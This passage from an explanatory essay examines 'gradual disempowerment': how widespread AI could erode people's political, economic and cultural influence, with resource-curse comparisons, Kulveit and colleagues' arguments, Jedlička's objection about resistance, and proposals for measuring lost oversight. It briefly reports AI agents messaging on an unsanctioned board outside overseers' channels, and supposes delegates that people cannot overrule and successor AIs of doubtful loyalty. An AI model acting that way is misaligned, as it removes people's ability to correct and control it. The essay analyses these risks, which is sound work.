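2. Educating people no longer makes the state richer or stronger, so the government has less reason to pay for schools.
3. Machines take over policing and fighting. Even a dictator currently needs people to carry out his orders, and they can refuse or let a rebellion succeed. Obedient machines would do neither.
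4. The government loses little by ignoring people, and it can predict protests and stop them early. Elections may continue, but AIs draft the laws, advise ministers on them and carry them out, in ways too complicated for voters to follow.

Suppose a strike would deprive a government of 60 of its 100 units of revenue, and meeting the strikers' demands would cost 10. The government gives in. If AIs do nearly all the work, a strike costs the government only 3, so it refuses, even though people still have the right to strike. In the sparing rule, w·h + r > c, r has fallen from 60 to 3 while c is still 10.

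Some writers call this the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" of many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that gets its money from oil needs educated taxpayers less, and often neglects its people. But this neglect is not inevitable, even in resource-rich countries. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

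Eibl and Hertog argue that much of the generosity of rulers like Oman's comes from fear of revolt. If AIs could reliably prevent revolts, that reason would disappear. Norway is a more hopeful case, since its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, so the state still needs its taxpayers. Oil also runs out and requires people to extract it, whereas AI may keep improving and eventually run without people.

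Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruins everyone who believes in it tends to disappear along with the communities that adopt it. If AIs could write, spread and act on ideas themselves, an ideology could keep spreading after ruining its human followers. Culture made for humans might also flourish but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever but have little effect on how modern states develop.

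Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but most economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is very rich. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them.

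### Votes, shares and delegates

People would still have votes and property at first, so they could elect a government that taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone an income. As long as that worked, they would not have been bypassed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a policy would solve one problem but worsen another, because people would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. A later government could cut the payments, and people would have less power to stop it than workers have now.

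Owning shares might help people stay rich without giving them influence. A woman might own shares in a company that raises its profits by polluting her drinking water. She would get a larger dividend but still have to drink the water, unless the shareholders could make the company stop. Votes and shares seem to protect people well while people also control the police and courts that enforce them, but much less once people lose that control.

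AI delegates could solve some of the problems of speed. A delegate that thinks as fast as the systems it deals with could read all 4,000 hospital orders, or object to the sale of the water rights before it went through. The earlier experiments on bargaining suggest that people with weaker delegates might get worse deals, but they would at least be represented.

Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* say it is hard to see how people could lose power if everyone had a loyal AI that looked after their interests and controlled their assets. Defenders reply that everyone could still end up worse off even if each AI did its job perfectly. Suppose each farmer's AI correctly advises him to replace his workers because his neighbours are replacing theirs. If all the farmers follow this advice, soon nobody in the district can afford to buy food.

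Clever delegates might also be very good at negotiating agreements to avoid such traps. The disagreement is partly about whether cooperation gets easier as everyone becomes smarter, and nobody knows whether it does. Even if it does, people would still need to be able to check and dismiss their delegates. If a delegate acts on what it thinks someone would want, and that person can't overrule it, their decisions no longer affect the outcome, even though their interests still count.

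Another hope is that well-designed AIs would refuse to help bypass people. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that gradual disempowerment is the sort of problem that would be solved by *corrigible* AI, which is roughly AI that helps people correct it and does not resist being switched off. This seems right if the people an AI would exclude are the ones who can correct it. But companies and governments build and run most AIs, and an AI that faithfully serves a company may replace its workers when told to. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that getting AIs to do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

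People might also accept a risk that a loyal AI had honestly explained to them. Suppose an AI tells a company that it can build a successor that would earn far more but has only a 90% chance of being loyal. The company might agree if it was about to lose to its competitors. After ten such successors, each loyal only if the AI that built it was, the chance that the last one was loyal would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

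### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways that losing influence in one area can lead to losing it in others, but not how people would notice and push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers.

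He expects AI to divide societies. People whose income depends on AI companies might form a bloc to defend those companies, while people who had lost their jobs or independence might form another to fight them. People's expectations of very powerful AI might also cause serious upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this a *social singularity*. He doubts that the loss of influence would be worldwide, because countries adopt technology in different ways. The European Union, for instance, has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might cope better.

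This is a good objection to any account in which people don't resist. But Jedlička also says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They lost to a government that still needed millions of other people to work and fight for it. A government that needed hardly anyone would have less reason to compromise, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make revolt harder too. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, but fewer people will have a reason to join in then because AI will have harmed fewer of them. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that limit AI fall behind those that don't.

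The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a gradual loss of human power would leave time to respond. People would understand the problem better once it had started, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it. In the extreme case where every human loses power, everyone would have a strong reason to prevent it. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, so the essay suggests working on that risk before gradual disempowerment.

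How convincing this argument is depends on whether people would recognise the problem while they could still do something about it. A town that slowly becomes dependent on one employer may recognise the danger only when the employer threatens to leave. People who benefit from AI might also oppose any change until they start to lose influence themselves. However, a commenter on a forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* complained that the argument has too few concrete scenarios and empirical claims, apart from examples such as oil states. Without more of them, it is hard to say what people should watch for.

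### Looking for lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and how much popular culture people still create. These would show how much AIs were doing, but not directly how much people could still change outcomes, since the woman with the pension has handed over every decision and kept all her influence.

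In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This suggests that people are rapidly handing over work they used to direct themselves. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. The figure doesn't measure how often supervisors overrule Claude or show whether they would notice when they should. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. This shows that agents can communicate outside the channels people give them, but not that people had lost the power to stop them.

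An organisation could test its own reviewers more directly. Airport security systems sometimes add a picture of a gun to the X-ray of an ordinary suitcase to see whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly add an absurd order, such as 9,000 left-footed slippers, to the manager's queue. If she approved it, the hospital would know that she wasn't really reviewing the orders. If she rejected it, the hospital would still have to check that her rejection had stopped the order.
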